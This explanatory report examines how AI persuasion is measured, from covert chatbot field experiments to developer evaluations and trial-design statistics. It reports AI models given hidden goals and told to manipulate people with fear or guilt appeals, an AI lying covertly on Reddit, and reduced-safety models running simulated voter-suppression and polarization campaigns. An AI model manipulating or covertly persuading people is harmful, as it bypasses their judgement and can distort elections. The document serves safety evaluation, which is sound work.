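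Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that fluent text doesn't attract an audience by itself, but the report covers older models, and the operations OpenAI caught may have been the clumsier ones. Tadepalli's observation that the bots he sees on social media don't seem to persuade anyone has the same selection problem, since he would mistake a successful bot for a person.

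Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on any election result. He writes that being persuasive is the "easy" part and that getting someone's attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the AI's messages costs almost nothing, so the saving would be far greater if reaching people were free.

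The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit, where AI accounts earned many deltas, fits this view. Linch considers it more realistic than most experiments because the AI lied and nobody had consented. But the posters had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI already had their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the laboratory results, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

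### How much reassurance do these results offer?

The field experiment tested one restrained instruction on one issue. A determined company could train a model to be persuasive instead of just changing its instructions, let it return to a subject more often, or steer its web searches towards sources that support the company's position. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust in a chatbot. The effect was larger among participants who trusted it more, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, though chance could explain the difference.

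Other features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in practice. The researchers picked an issue on which people are easy to persuade, paid for ten conversations a week and changed the home page to encourage people to discuss relevant subjects. On their platform, 1.8 percent of conversations dealt with economic problems, but only 0.3 percent with immigration and 0.04 percent with abortion. A chatbot would have had far fewer chances to argue about immigration or abortion, and most people's views on them would have been firmer.

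A small effect can still decide an election, but only a very close one. Suppose half the electorate uses a company's chatbot, half of those users oppose the company's preferred side, and hidden persuasion wins over 1 in 100 of those opponents, as the estimate for the ballot proposal implies. The company's side gains 0.25 votes per 100 and the other side loses as many, so the margin moves by half a point. However, the 1 in 100 estimate is also compatible with no effect.

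Opportunities for persuasion may also grow as more people ask chatbots about politics. About 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections and voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for advice on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Almost 6 percent involved politics and social issues more broadly. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even half a percent of their conversations is a large number. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than average, and such people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

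## How do AI developers test persuasion, and what do their numbers mean?

AI developers often test persuasion without people. They have a model try to persuade another model, or have an AI judge score the model's writing. The eight-week field experiment needed thousands of paid users, and a company about to release a model usually wants an answer sooner. It may also want to test uses too harmful to try on volunteers.

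### Can a test result affect a release?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work for an influence campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. The thresholds belong to the framework that Anthropic uses to comply with European and Californian rules, and Anthropic takes outside testers' findings under that framework into account in its launch decisions. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the system card for the next version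 also covers malicious influence campaigns.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. According to Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which includes an assessment of manipulation, a model that passes such a threshold may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists manipulation among its misuse risks and sets out security and deployment measures for these risks.

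xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside assessments for weapons and hacking. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3 refers to manipulation or a related concept, according to Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but a reference isn't a test.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework addresses in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and some critics objected. The framework still has thresholds for other risks, such as cybersecurity, for which OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. A high persuasion score no longer crosses such a threshold, although OpenAI can still test persuasion and act on the results in other ways.

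### What the scores measure

| What the developer measures | What the developer compares it with |
|---|---|
| The views of people who talked with the AI | The views of a randomly assigned control group |
| How convincing a text seems to a human or AI rater | Another text, or nothing |
| How a model's replies rank among human replies | Human replies, but not the absence of a reply |
| Whether one model gets money or a secret word out of another | Usually nothing |
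| How often a model attempts persuasion or manipulation | Sometimes the same model without a persuasive goal |

Only the first method can measure how much an AI changes people's minds. The others may still be useful if their results predict that effect, but developers have to check this against experiments with people.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or rated their preference between two invented health supplements. Software then randomly divided them into three groups of about equal size:

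- One group chatted with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- Another group chatted with a version that had the same kind of goal, but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- The control group turned over cards with written arguments. The cards favoured one side too, so these people also met with persuasion.

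The table covers people who started on the opposite side from the one Gemini or the cards promoted, and shows how many switched.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the bottom row, 197 of the 484 people in the Gemini group, or 41 percent, dropped the supplement they had preferred. So did 234 of the 505 people who read six short cards, or 46 percent. Without this control group, the 41 percent would look like a success for Gemini. The difference between Gemini and the cards is −5.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −12 to 0.5, so there is no sign that this version of Gemini persuaded people better than the cards.

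It may still have had an effect, because the cards also argued for a side and the study had no neutral control group. The finance result is easier to interpret. The manipulative version beat the cards by 30 points, and if the cards persuaded anyone on balance, its effect compared with a neutral chat was even larger.

The choice of control group also makes it hard to compare topics. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were more persuasive than the other cards, which makes Gemini look weaker on health. But Gemini may actually have been weaker on health, since participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive there than on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards may have made it less engaging.

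The researchers also found that participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, and they warn that results from one region may not apply to another. That may be true, but these comparisons pool the people who talked with Gemini and the people who read cards, so they show that the populations differ in how often they change their answers or act on them, not whether Gemini's effect differs between them.

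Some of the persuasion carried over into behaviour. After talking with the manipulative version, 62 percent of participants in the finance experiments put some of a small bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52 percent after reading the cards. On public policy, 40 percent agreed to sign a petition, against 34 percent. The researchers detected no difference in donations to a campaign group or in spending on a trial of the supplement. (They had invented the funds, campaign groups and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.)

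### Manipulating more often without persuading more people

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. An AI judge checked its messages about public policy for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one technique in 30.3 percent of messages when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. Yet the share of people who switched sides was similar, at 49 percent with the instructions and 46 percent without them, and chance could easily explain the difference. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor substitute for measuring persuasion.

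People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged some group of people. The appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired. But Gemini chose when to use each technique, so it may have used these when a person was already resisting.

The researchers count manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass a person's judgement. On that view, the frequency of attempts is worth knowing in itself, but the measured frequency depends heavily on the judge. The judge correctly classified 95 percent of clear examples, but only 57 percent of a set of mostly borderline cases.

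### Replies that seem persuasive

It is much easier to ask a rater how convincing a text is than to find out whether it changes anyone's mind. OpenAI's best-known test of this kind has a model reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView and gives its replies a percentile rank among replies that people wrote. A reply at the 80th percentile seems more persuasive to raters than 80 percent of the human replies.

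Suppose that the ratings perfectly match the replies' real effects, and that the effects of human replies follow a bell curve with an average of m points and a standard deviation of s. The effect of a reply at the 80th percentile is then

m + 0.84s.

If human replies move readers by 0.5 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, this percentile comes to about 0.9 points. If the average is 5 points and the standard deviation is 3, it comes to about 7.5. The same percentile could describe a reply that hardly matters or one with a large effect, because the test doesn't include people who read no reply.

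Ordinary forum comments are also an easy standard to beat. In the University of Zurich's experiment, only 2.7 percent of human comments earned a delta. Once a model outranks nearly everyone, its percentile can hardly rise further, even if the next version is much more persuasive.

AI judges make ratings even cheaper. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests that need no human participants and ran them on the same 15 models. In one test, a model explains why one argument is better than another, and a judge compares its explanation with one by GPT-4. The judge agreed with human raters 77 percent of the time, which is reasonable evidence that its judgments reflect what people find convincing. In another test, a model tries to talk a reluctant simulated person into a harmless request, and a judge rates the model's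 effectiveness from 1 to 5. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated person agrees.

### Games over money and secret words

Two of the nine tests come from OpenAI's 2024 system card for its model o1. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from another model, which has $100 to give away. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to steer another model into using a secret word without the other model guessing the aim.

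Neither score subtracts what would have happened without the persuasion. The model with the money might donate to anyone who asks politely, and a common word can come up in any conversation. Developers would find it unusually easy to correct for this, because they can restart a simulated persuadee as often as necessary, with and without the persuasion, and compare the averages. This would give a good estimate of the effect on that model, though not on a person.

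A low score is ambiguous too. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play any of the MakeMeSay games as Dementaviciute and colleagues set them up. They counted refusals as failures to persuade, so its score of zero doesn't show whether it could do the task.

Some models decline less openly. In a third test, each model had to write paragraphs supporting false answers to factual questions, and the researchers checked whether another model then gave the false answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 percent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91 percent of the time. If corrections never mislead the other model, the overall score is roughly

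share of paragraphs that support the claim × success rate of those paragraphs = 0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 0.33.

A model with the median success rate of 63 percent that declined only 12 percent of the time, the lowest share in the study, would score 0.88 × 0.63 ≈ 0.55. The better persuader would get the lower score. (The 91 percent may be somewhat flattering, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have supported mainly the claims that were easiest to defend.)

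Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a version of the model with less safety training, as Anthropic does in its test of influence campaigns.

### A score of 29.5 out of 32

In Anthropic's test, the model runs a campaign on simulated social media platforms, where it can create accounts, publish posts and track how they perform. It has to keep the campaign going for several weeks of simulated time despite account bans and posting limits. The task is either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. The published score is the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

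A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 28.5 for polarization. The equivalent version of its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 24.0 and 23.5. The fully trained models refused both tasks.

These results are good evidence that the newer model is better at the practical work of running a campaign. They don't show how many voters such a campaign would keep at home, because AI models played all the users. A score of 29.5 isn't a percentage of people persuaded, and a rise from 24.0 to 29.5 doesn't mean the newer model would persuade 23 percent more people.

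Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive", although both scores were in the range it associates with Tier 2. One reason it gave was that the model had come close to the test's maximum score, so the test no longer clearly separates models near the threshold. The other was that part of the Tier 2 definition concerns things that only people can experience, such as coming to trust the model or holding a changed belief for a long time.

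Both reasons are sound, but they apply to any capable model given this test. The test can't establish that a model has reached Tier 2, however well the model does against simulated users. Anthropic released the model and said it was strengthening its mitigations and developing a more realistic evaluation.

### Do simulated persuadees react like people?

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary chatbots are unreliable stand-ins for people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how beliefs change during a conversation in people and in simulated people. Language models given simple instructions to play a person scored 64 for human-likeness, while a human reference scored 80. A simulator that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81. Better simulators therefore seem possible, though resembling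 people in one study doesn't guarantee correct predictions about a new model or topic.

Simulated participants may also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the share of Gemini's messages that contained manipulative techniques rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent when Gemini was told to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent when it was not. The researchers think this was probably because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. If so, tests that use them could exaggerate how often people would encounter manipulation.

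The simulated conversations allowed one comparison that the experiments with people lacked. When Gemini's only task was to help someone reach a decision, the share was 1.9 percent. Giving it a side to argue for, without telling it to manipulate, added about 20 percentage points.

Changing the model that plays the persuadee matters less. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Claude model in place of GPT-4.1 mini, and the persuaders' rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But two language models can agree with each other and both differ from people. In the earlier research that Dementaviciute and colleagues summarise, automated tests matched human judgements well when scoring arguments, but less consistently when trying to measure changes in belief or behaviour.

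### Fifteen models and nine rankings

The nine tests ranked the same models in substantially different orders, but if they measured a single ability, the orders should be roughly the same. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues set aside one unreliable test and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of the others. The average was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

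Refusals explain some of the disagreement, since leaving them out raised the average correlation to 0.34. The kind of task seems to matter too. The average correlation was 0.56 among five tests that mostly involve open argument, but 0.03 among three that involve deception or trickery. With so few tests, this pattern could be partly due to chance.

Even when tests agree, they may be measuring general ability rather than persuasion. On the test in which models argue for subjective claims, the models' ranking correlated at 0.90 with their scores on general benchmarks of knowledge and following instructions. A developer could therefore learn nearly as much about the order of the models from benchmarks that don't test persuasion.

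### Are the reasons for using substitutes good ones?

Simulated persuadees are faster and cheaper to use than people. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored 2,480 attempts for each model, or 37,200 in total, while Google DeepMind needed more than 10,000 people to study one model. But more attempts reduce only random error. If simulated persuadees give in more easily than people, the results will overstate persuasion even after a million more conversations.

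The ethical argument for simulation depends on the task. Nobody should run a real voter suppression campaign to see whether it works, so Anthropic's scenarios have to be simulations. Many other questions can be studied without causing real harm. Google DeepMind used invented supplements and small bonuses, and in the experiments on conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, the AI corrected its false claims afterwards.

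Developers also use cheap tests to compare versions of a model. The tests are better suited to this than to estimating effects on people, because if a simulated persuadee exaggerates every version's effect by the same number of points, the difference between two versions is still correct. But the bias may change if a new version refuses more often or writes in a style that appeals to AI judges more than to people. Among the five most advanced models in the comparison of nine tests, the average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.00, so a developer could easily reach a different conclusion about which model is most persuasive by choosing another test.

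### What the EU's code of practice asks

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the AI Act, commit to assessing systemic risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code and the Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act, for example, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

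Most of the developers' tests measure what a model does, so they give only indirect evidence of harmful outcomes. Experiments with people give more direct evidence, but researchers can't deliberately cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that companies should assess manipulative behaviour as well as outcomes, partly because they can observe a model's behaviour reliably before releasing it.

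Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a company used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals.

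## What should an evaluation of AI persuasion be required to include?

Companies have no agreed standard for testing how persuasive their models are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes one for a wider class of studies, in which researchers randomly decide who uses an AI and then measure what people do. It has 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles come from a 2002 successor to Campbell and Stanley's book. They concern whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the numbers are precise enough to support the conclusion. The fifth is that outsiders should be able to check the work. The guidelines focus on how well people perform tasks with AI, so persuasion needs some rules of its own. Each of these rules prevents a particular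 mistake, and several of the mistakes happen before anyone has talked to the AI.

### Before the first conversation

An evaluation should name the population its claim is about and count everyone it approached, because people who take part differ from people who don't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* invited 4.97 million registered voters by email. Of these, 7,099 started the first survey, 4,423 completed it and enrolled, 3,160 entered the experiment, and 2,566 answered the final survey. About one in 1,600 invited voters entered the experiment. The participants were also more politically active, since 83 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent of everyone on the voter rolls in the same states.

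Losing people before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison between groups, because every group is drawn from the same remaining volunteers. But it limits who the result applies to, and readers can judge that only if they know how many people remained at each stage.

Researchers should also record people's views before the experiment starts, because people are poor judges of whether their own answers have changed. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked people for their views on a policy twice in one survey, then asked whether those views had changed. About 30 percent had given a different answer the second time. Of these people, half said their view had stayed about the same, and 11 percent reported a change in the opposite direction. Some of them may have been right, since answers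 can vary through noise, but then a count of changed answers would not accurately measure changes in view.

The first rating has to come before random assignment. Researchers can then use it to decide who takes part, and the assignment can't influence that decision. The first rating should also combine several questions to reduce noise, as Hackenburg and colleagues did by averaging three ratings.

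Random assignment prevents the persuader or the participants from choosing who is exposed to the persuasion. If the groups are small, chance can still put more sceptics in one than in another. The eight-week experiment reduced this risk by sorting people into 158 blocks of 20 with similar opinions on universal basic income, use of the chatbot and trust in it. It then randomly assigned nine people from each block to the hidden persuasion, seven to the control group and four to the open persuasive chat.

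Two further problems are specific to AI. A company may update its model during a study, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the same version throughout. People in the control group may also use an AI on their own. In a study that lasts weeks, some might ask another chatbot about the policy the study covers, which would make the persuasive chatbot's effect look smaller.

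The control group's activity must match the claim. If the claim is that an AI changes minds, the control group should have a similar experience without the persuasion. If the claim is that a new model is more persuasive than the previous one, the control group should get the previous model, with the same instructions and topics. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten political questions. Some texts came from GPT-4, some from three versions of a small model that the researchers had trained, and some were neutral. People who read GPT-4's texts changed their views about as much as people who read the neutral ones, with a difference of −0.01 standard deviations. Without the neutral texts, any movement among GPT-4's readers would have looked like persuasion. But with roughly 167 people per group,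 the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so GPT-4 may still have had a modest effect.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who choose an outcome after seeing the data can nearly always find one that looks impressive. Suppose an AI has no effect and its developer tries ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is

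1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Researchers have the same freedom in choosing cutoffs for counting conversions. The remedy is to publicly register the outcomes, cutoffs, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting any results. Readers can then see any departures from the plan. Velez and colleagues list six, including that they had not specified how to convert their five-point scale into votes. The figures of 1 and 21 percent of votes moved are therefore less secure than the main results, which used a registered outcome.

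For new causal claims, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also replaces the usual 5 percent significance threshold with 0.5 percent. The effect of the eight weeks of hidden persuasion wouldn't meet that standard, though that of the single open chat easily would. The stricter threshold requires about 70 percent more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect, which seems reasonable when the finding might delay a model's release. However, a developer shouldn't treat a result that narrowly misses the threshold as evidence of safety.

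Publishing the data and code lets others find mistakes that registration can't prevent. About a quarter of articles in fields that require this contain non-trivial coding errors, according to research cited in the same guidelines. The errors in the 2024 conspiracy study became known after others tried to reproduce its numbers from the public data.

The persuader should have no part in scoring the outcome. Pregnancy-centre staff both counselled the women and recorded their decisions, and anyone in that position can unintentionally score doubtful cases in their own favour. Hackenburg and colleagues paid some of their human persuaders a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. If those persuaders had also asked the final questions, they would have had a financial reason to press for a favourable answer. A chatbot that ends by asking whether it has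 changed your mind creates a similar problem, so a separate survey should ask instead. People or AI judges who score essays, transcripts or interviews shouldn't know which group each one came from.

### Why adjusting beats comparing raw changes

The regression used in the large experiments adjusts the final ratings for the first ones. This is more precise than subtracting each person's first rating from the final one and comparing the average changes, though both methods are fair with random assignment.

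Let F be the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, and I the gap between their average first ratings, which is rarely exactly zero. The estimated effect is

E = F − b × I.

The regression uses the data to estimate b, the share of a difference in first ratings that normally remains in the final ratings. Comparing only the final ratings is the same as setting b to 0, and comparing raw changes is the same as setting it to 1. If both ratings have the same spread, b equals the correlation between them within each group.

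Suppose the persuasion group happens to start 2 points higher, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.8. Because of regression to the mean, we would expect 1.6 points of that head start to remain without any persuasion. An analysis that ignores the first ratings adds those 1.6 points to the AI's measured effect. A regression that adjusts for the first ratings subtracts them. Comparing raw changes subtracts the full 2 points, which makes the AI look 0.4 points weaker than it is.

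The same choice determines how much noise is left in the estimate. If the ratings have a standard deviation of SD and a correlation of r, the variance that remains for each person is

- SD² when researchers compare only final ratings,
- 2(1 − r) × SD² when they compare raw changes,
- (1 − r²) × SD² when they use the regression.

The regression never leaves more noise than raw changes do, because 1 − r² equals (1 − r)(1 + r) and 1 + r is never more than 2. If r is below 0.5, comparing raw changes is noisier than ignoring the first ratings.

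Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for the policy under discussion and for how many conversations each person had already had. Their model accounts for the similarity between conversations that share a persuader or a participant. Otherwise, the roughly 1,000 conversations held by 18 canvassers in the fundraising experiment would have counted as 1,000 independent tests of canvassing, although they are much better evidence about those 18 people than about canvassers in general.

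### How many people does a study need?

A study that is too small can miss a real effect and make a persuasive model look harmless. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size (this chance is called power) while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) / effect².

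The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. If the standard deviation is 25 points and the true effect is 5 points, each group needs about 392 people without first ratings, where r is 0 in the formula. With first ratings that correlate at 0.8 with the final ones, each group needs about 141. The table compares the three analyses for the same 5-point effect.

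| Correlation between ratings | Final ratings only | Raw changes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 392 per group | 157 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 392 | 294 |
| 0.3 | 392 | 549 | 357 |

The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. For an effect of 1 point, each group needs about 9,800 people without first ratings and 3,530 with them. Comparing two models also takes many people, because one model's lead over the other is usually smaller than either model's effect. Detecting a 2-point lead takes about 880 people per model, even with good first ratings.

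The expected effect is therefore the most important number in the calculation and the easiest to get wrong. Dalmiere and colleagues based theirs on an earlier study in which personal information had raised GPT-4's odds of persuading people by 81 percent. They converted this into 0.33 standard deviations and calculated that they needed 731 people in total. But the earlier figure came from debates, and they were studying written texts and different models. It is safer to start from the smallest effect that would matter, which could be 1 point for a close election and might be much more for a fundraising scam.

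The same arithmetic applies to studies that find no effect. If a study with 141 people per group estimates an effect of zero, its confidence interval still runs from about −3.5 to 3.5 points. That rules out a large effect, but not a smaller one that could matter in an election.

### People who leave before the end

People may leave the groups for different reasons, so an evaluation should report how many people each group lost and what views those people held at the start. In the eight-week experiment, 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had stayed in different groups.

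When more people drop out of one group than the other, researchers can calculate how much this might change the result. Suppose each group has 500 people, and 475 finish the neutral chat but only 450 finish the persuasive one. The 475 then seem to include about 25 people who would have quit the persuasive chat. Since nobody knows which 25, the researchers calculate the effect twice, once without the 25 highest final ratings in the neutral group and once without the 25 lowest. The two results, called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, are the largest and smallest effects compatible with the data, apart from sampling error, for people who would have finished either chat.

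If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, removing those 25 people shifts the neutral group's average by about 2.8 points, so an estimated effect of 5 points could be anywhere from 2.2 to 7.8. If researchers trim only the part of each final rating that the first rating doesn't predict, the standard deviation falls to 15 and the range narrows to 3.3 to 6.7.

The method assumes that persuasion can make people quit but never keeps someone who would have quit the neutral chat. If that's wrong, the people who remain in each group may not be comparable, even when both groups lose the same share. For example, a persuasive chat might lose its angriest opponents while a dull neutral chat loses the people most interested in politics.

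Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to check whether unequal dropout between groups could explain the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead stayed above zero at both the lower and upper bounds. Other AI studies assume that people who dropped out hadn't changed their minds. This is easier, but it isn't the worst case, because the chatbot may have hardened some people's views and so led them to leave.

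### Months later, and outside the survey

A claim about lasting influence needs a follow-up. Researchers should commit to it before they see the first results. Otherwise they may cancel it when the main effect is small, as Velez and colleagues did. They should also invite back everyone who took part.

A follow-up needs more people than the main experiment because the effect has usually shrunk, the first rating predicts the later one less well, and some participants don't return. Suppose the remaining effect is 2 points and the correlation between the two ratings has dropped to 0.6. Detecting the effect then takes about 1,570 people per group. If 69 percent come back, as in the ten-month follow-up of AI and human persuaders, each group has to start with almost 2,300.

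An evaluation used to support claims about what people will do should measure what they do, such as whether they sign a petition or give away money they could have kept. Attitudes are a poor substitute, since the kind of chat that changes attitudes most may not produce the most signatures.

A claim about AI's influence on a whole population also requires measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as Velez and colleagues recommend for future evaluations. This is hard to predict. When they replayed 100 opening messages from real conversations in preparation for their experiment, the instructions they chose led the chatbot to raise universal basic income in 23 to 30 percent of them. In the experiment, it did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations. The replayed messages may have been more relevant to the subject than everyday ones, but a company that relied on such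 a test could overestimate exposure several times over. AI developers can count how often their models argue for a position in real conversations, which outside researchers can't easily do.

### Does asking first change the answer?

The most common objection to recording people's views beforehand is that asking the question may change the result. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) dismissed this worry in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, after six studies in which designs with and without a first measurement tended to give the same results.

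In a larger test, Jordan and colleagues then repeated six well-known political science experiments in three samples totaling 13,163 people. For each person, they randomly chose which experiments would include an earlier question. Asking first reduced the measured effect by 20 percent on average (confidence interval about 12 to 29 percent) and cut the standard error by about half. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't lessen this reduction and may have made it slightly larger.

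Whether the gain in precision is worth the bias depends on the size of the study. With a true effect of 5 points, a 20 percent reduction makes the estimate 1 point too low on average. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. For n people per group, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to

1,250 / n without first ratings, and 1 + 450 / n with them.

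The two are equal when n is 800. Asking first brings the estimate closer to the truth on average in smaller studies, but not in larger ones. For a 1-point effect, the bias is only 0.2 points, and asking first remains better until there are 20,000 people per group. Jordan and colleagues still recommend first measurements for most survey experiments, although the summary of a revised version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends them only for "many" uses.

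If asking people for their views beforehand makes persuasion look weaker, a developer might understate a safety risk by reporting an effect of 4 points when the real one is 5. An evaluation can check for this by leaving the first question out for a random part of the sample and seeing whether the effect is larger there. The 20 percent reduction comes from tests of wording changes and short pieces of information, so it might differ for a 15-minute chat.

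### Time, money and consent

Developers release models often, and running a trial for each one could be slow and expensive. Testing only for large effects is fairly cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, two groups of 141 people who each spend half an hour on the study would cost about £1,700, before recruitment fees and staff time. A trial that could detect a 1-point effect would cost about £42,000. Much of the difficulty in their experiments came from the human persuaders, who had to be online at the same time as the participants, during a four-hour window each day. A comparison between AI models doesn't need human persuaders, and several models can share one control group.

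Not every small update needs a full trial. Developers could use automated tests to look for changes between versions, and run another trial with human participants when they release a new model, train one to persuade or give it a new way to reach people. Automated tests can't replace these trials because they differ too much in which models they rank as most persuasive.

The ethical objection is harder to answer. A successful experiment leaves people believing something because a researcher's chatbot argued for it, and the chatbot may have used bad arguments or false claims. Informed consent partly addresses this. Participants in the eight-week experiment knew they might encounter persuasive material, though not on which subject, and the researchers set up alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations. This design was closer to everyday use than a typical survey experiment, and it avoided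 the secrecy that caused the dispute on Reddit. Researchers can also choose subjects where a changed opinion does little damage, correct any false claims afterwards and have an independent committee review the plan.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes one risk that these precautions don't fully cover, which is that people who resist a chatbot may end up more convinced of a false belief than before. In conversations from the 2024 conspiracy study, Wardle and her colleagues found participants who dismissed the AI as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". A good average result could hide harm to such people, so an evaluation should report how many people in each group moved away from the AI's position. The control group's figure is needed for comparison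 because noise alone will make some people in that group do the same.

The other risk is to privacy, because people reveal personal things when they argue about their beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, partly for this reason and partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. Outsiders can therefore repeat the statistical analysis but can't check most of the factual claims the AI made. Letting approved researchers read the transcripts under supervision might be a compromise, though the institute's policy forbids sharing them with third parties.

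Wardle and colleagues also consider randomized trials essential but insufficient, because an argument's effect depends on what people think they are talking to. One person may treat a chatbot as an expert and another as a company's mouthpiece. Interviews and close reading of transcripts can reveal such differences and suggest why an AI failed to persuade somebody. These methods can't show how many people it persuaded, so an evaluation should include them alongside a control group.

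### When a count on its own is useful

A count without a control group can be an early warning. If the share of users who say a chatbot changed their vote rises from 2 to 20 in a thousand after an update, the developer has good reason to run a controlled trial. The trial is still needed because an approaching election might explain the rise.

A low count can also be reassuring. If 300 people who oppose a policy talk with a chatbot and only 6 support it afterwards, the chat won over at most those 6. If none of the 300 had changed sides, the true rate of changing sides among similar people would probably be below about 1 percent. This assumes the answers are honest and not very noisy, and it doesn't rule out smaller shifts that stop short of support.

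Sometimes researchers already know that almost nobody changes without persuasion. In two experiments on conspiracy beliefs, only 2.4 and 1.5 percent of the control groups crossed the midpoint. Suppose a new study used the same questions, recruitment and timing, and found that 27 percent crossed it after a chat. If the untreated rate was between 1 and 3 percent, the effect would be 24 to 26 points, so the uncertainty would hardly matter. But if only 4 percent had crossed, the same uncertainty would leave an effect of 1 to 3 points. The low rate also has to come from control groups in similar studies, not from a general belief that people are stubborn.

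In other cases the untreated rate is zero by design. For example, nobody will donate to a charity invented for the study unless someone asks them to. If 15 of 100 people donate after a chat with an AI, the chat caused all 15 donations. But some of the 15 might have donated after a one-line request, so the count doesn't measure the AI's skill at persuasion.

### A checklist for readers

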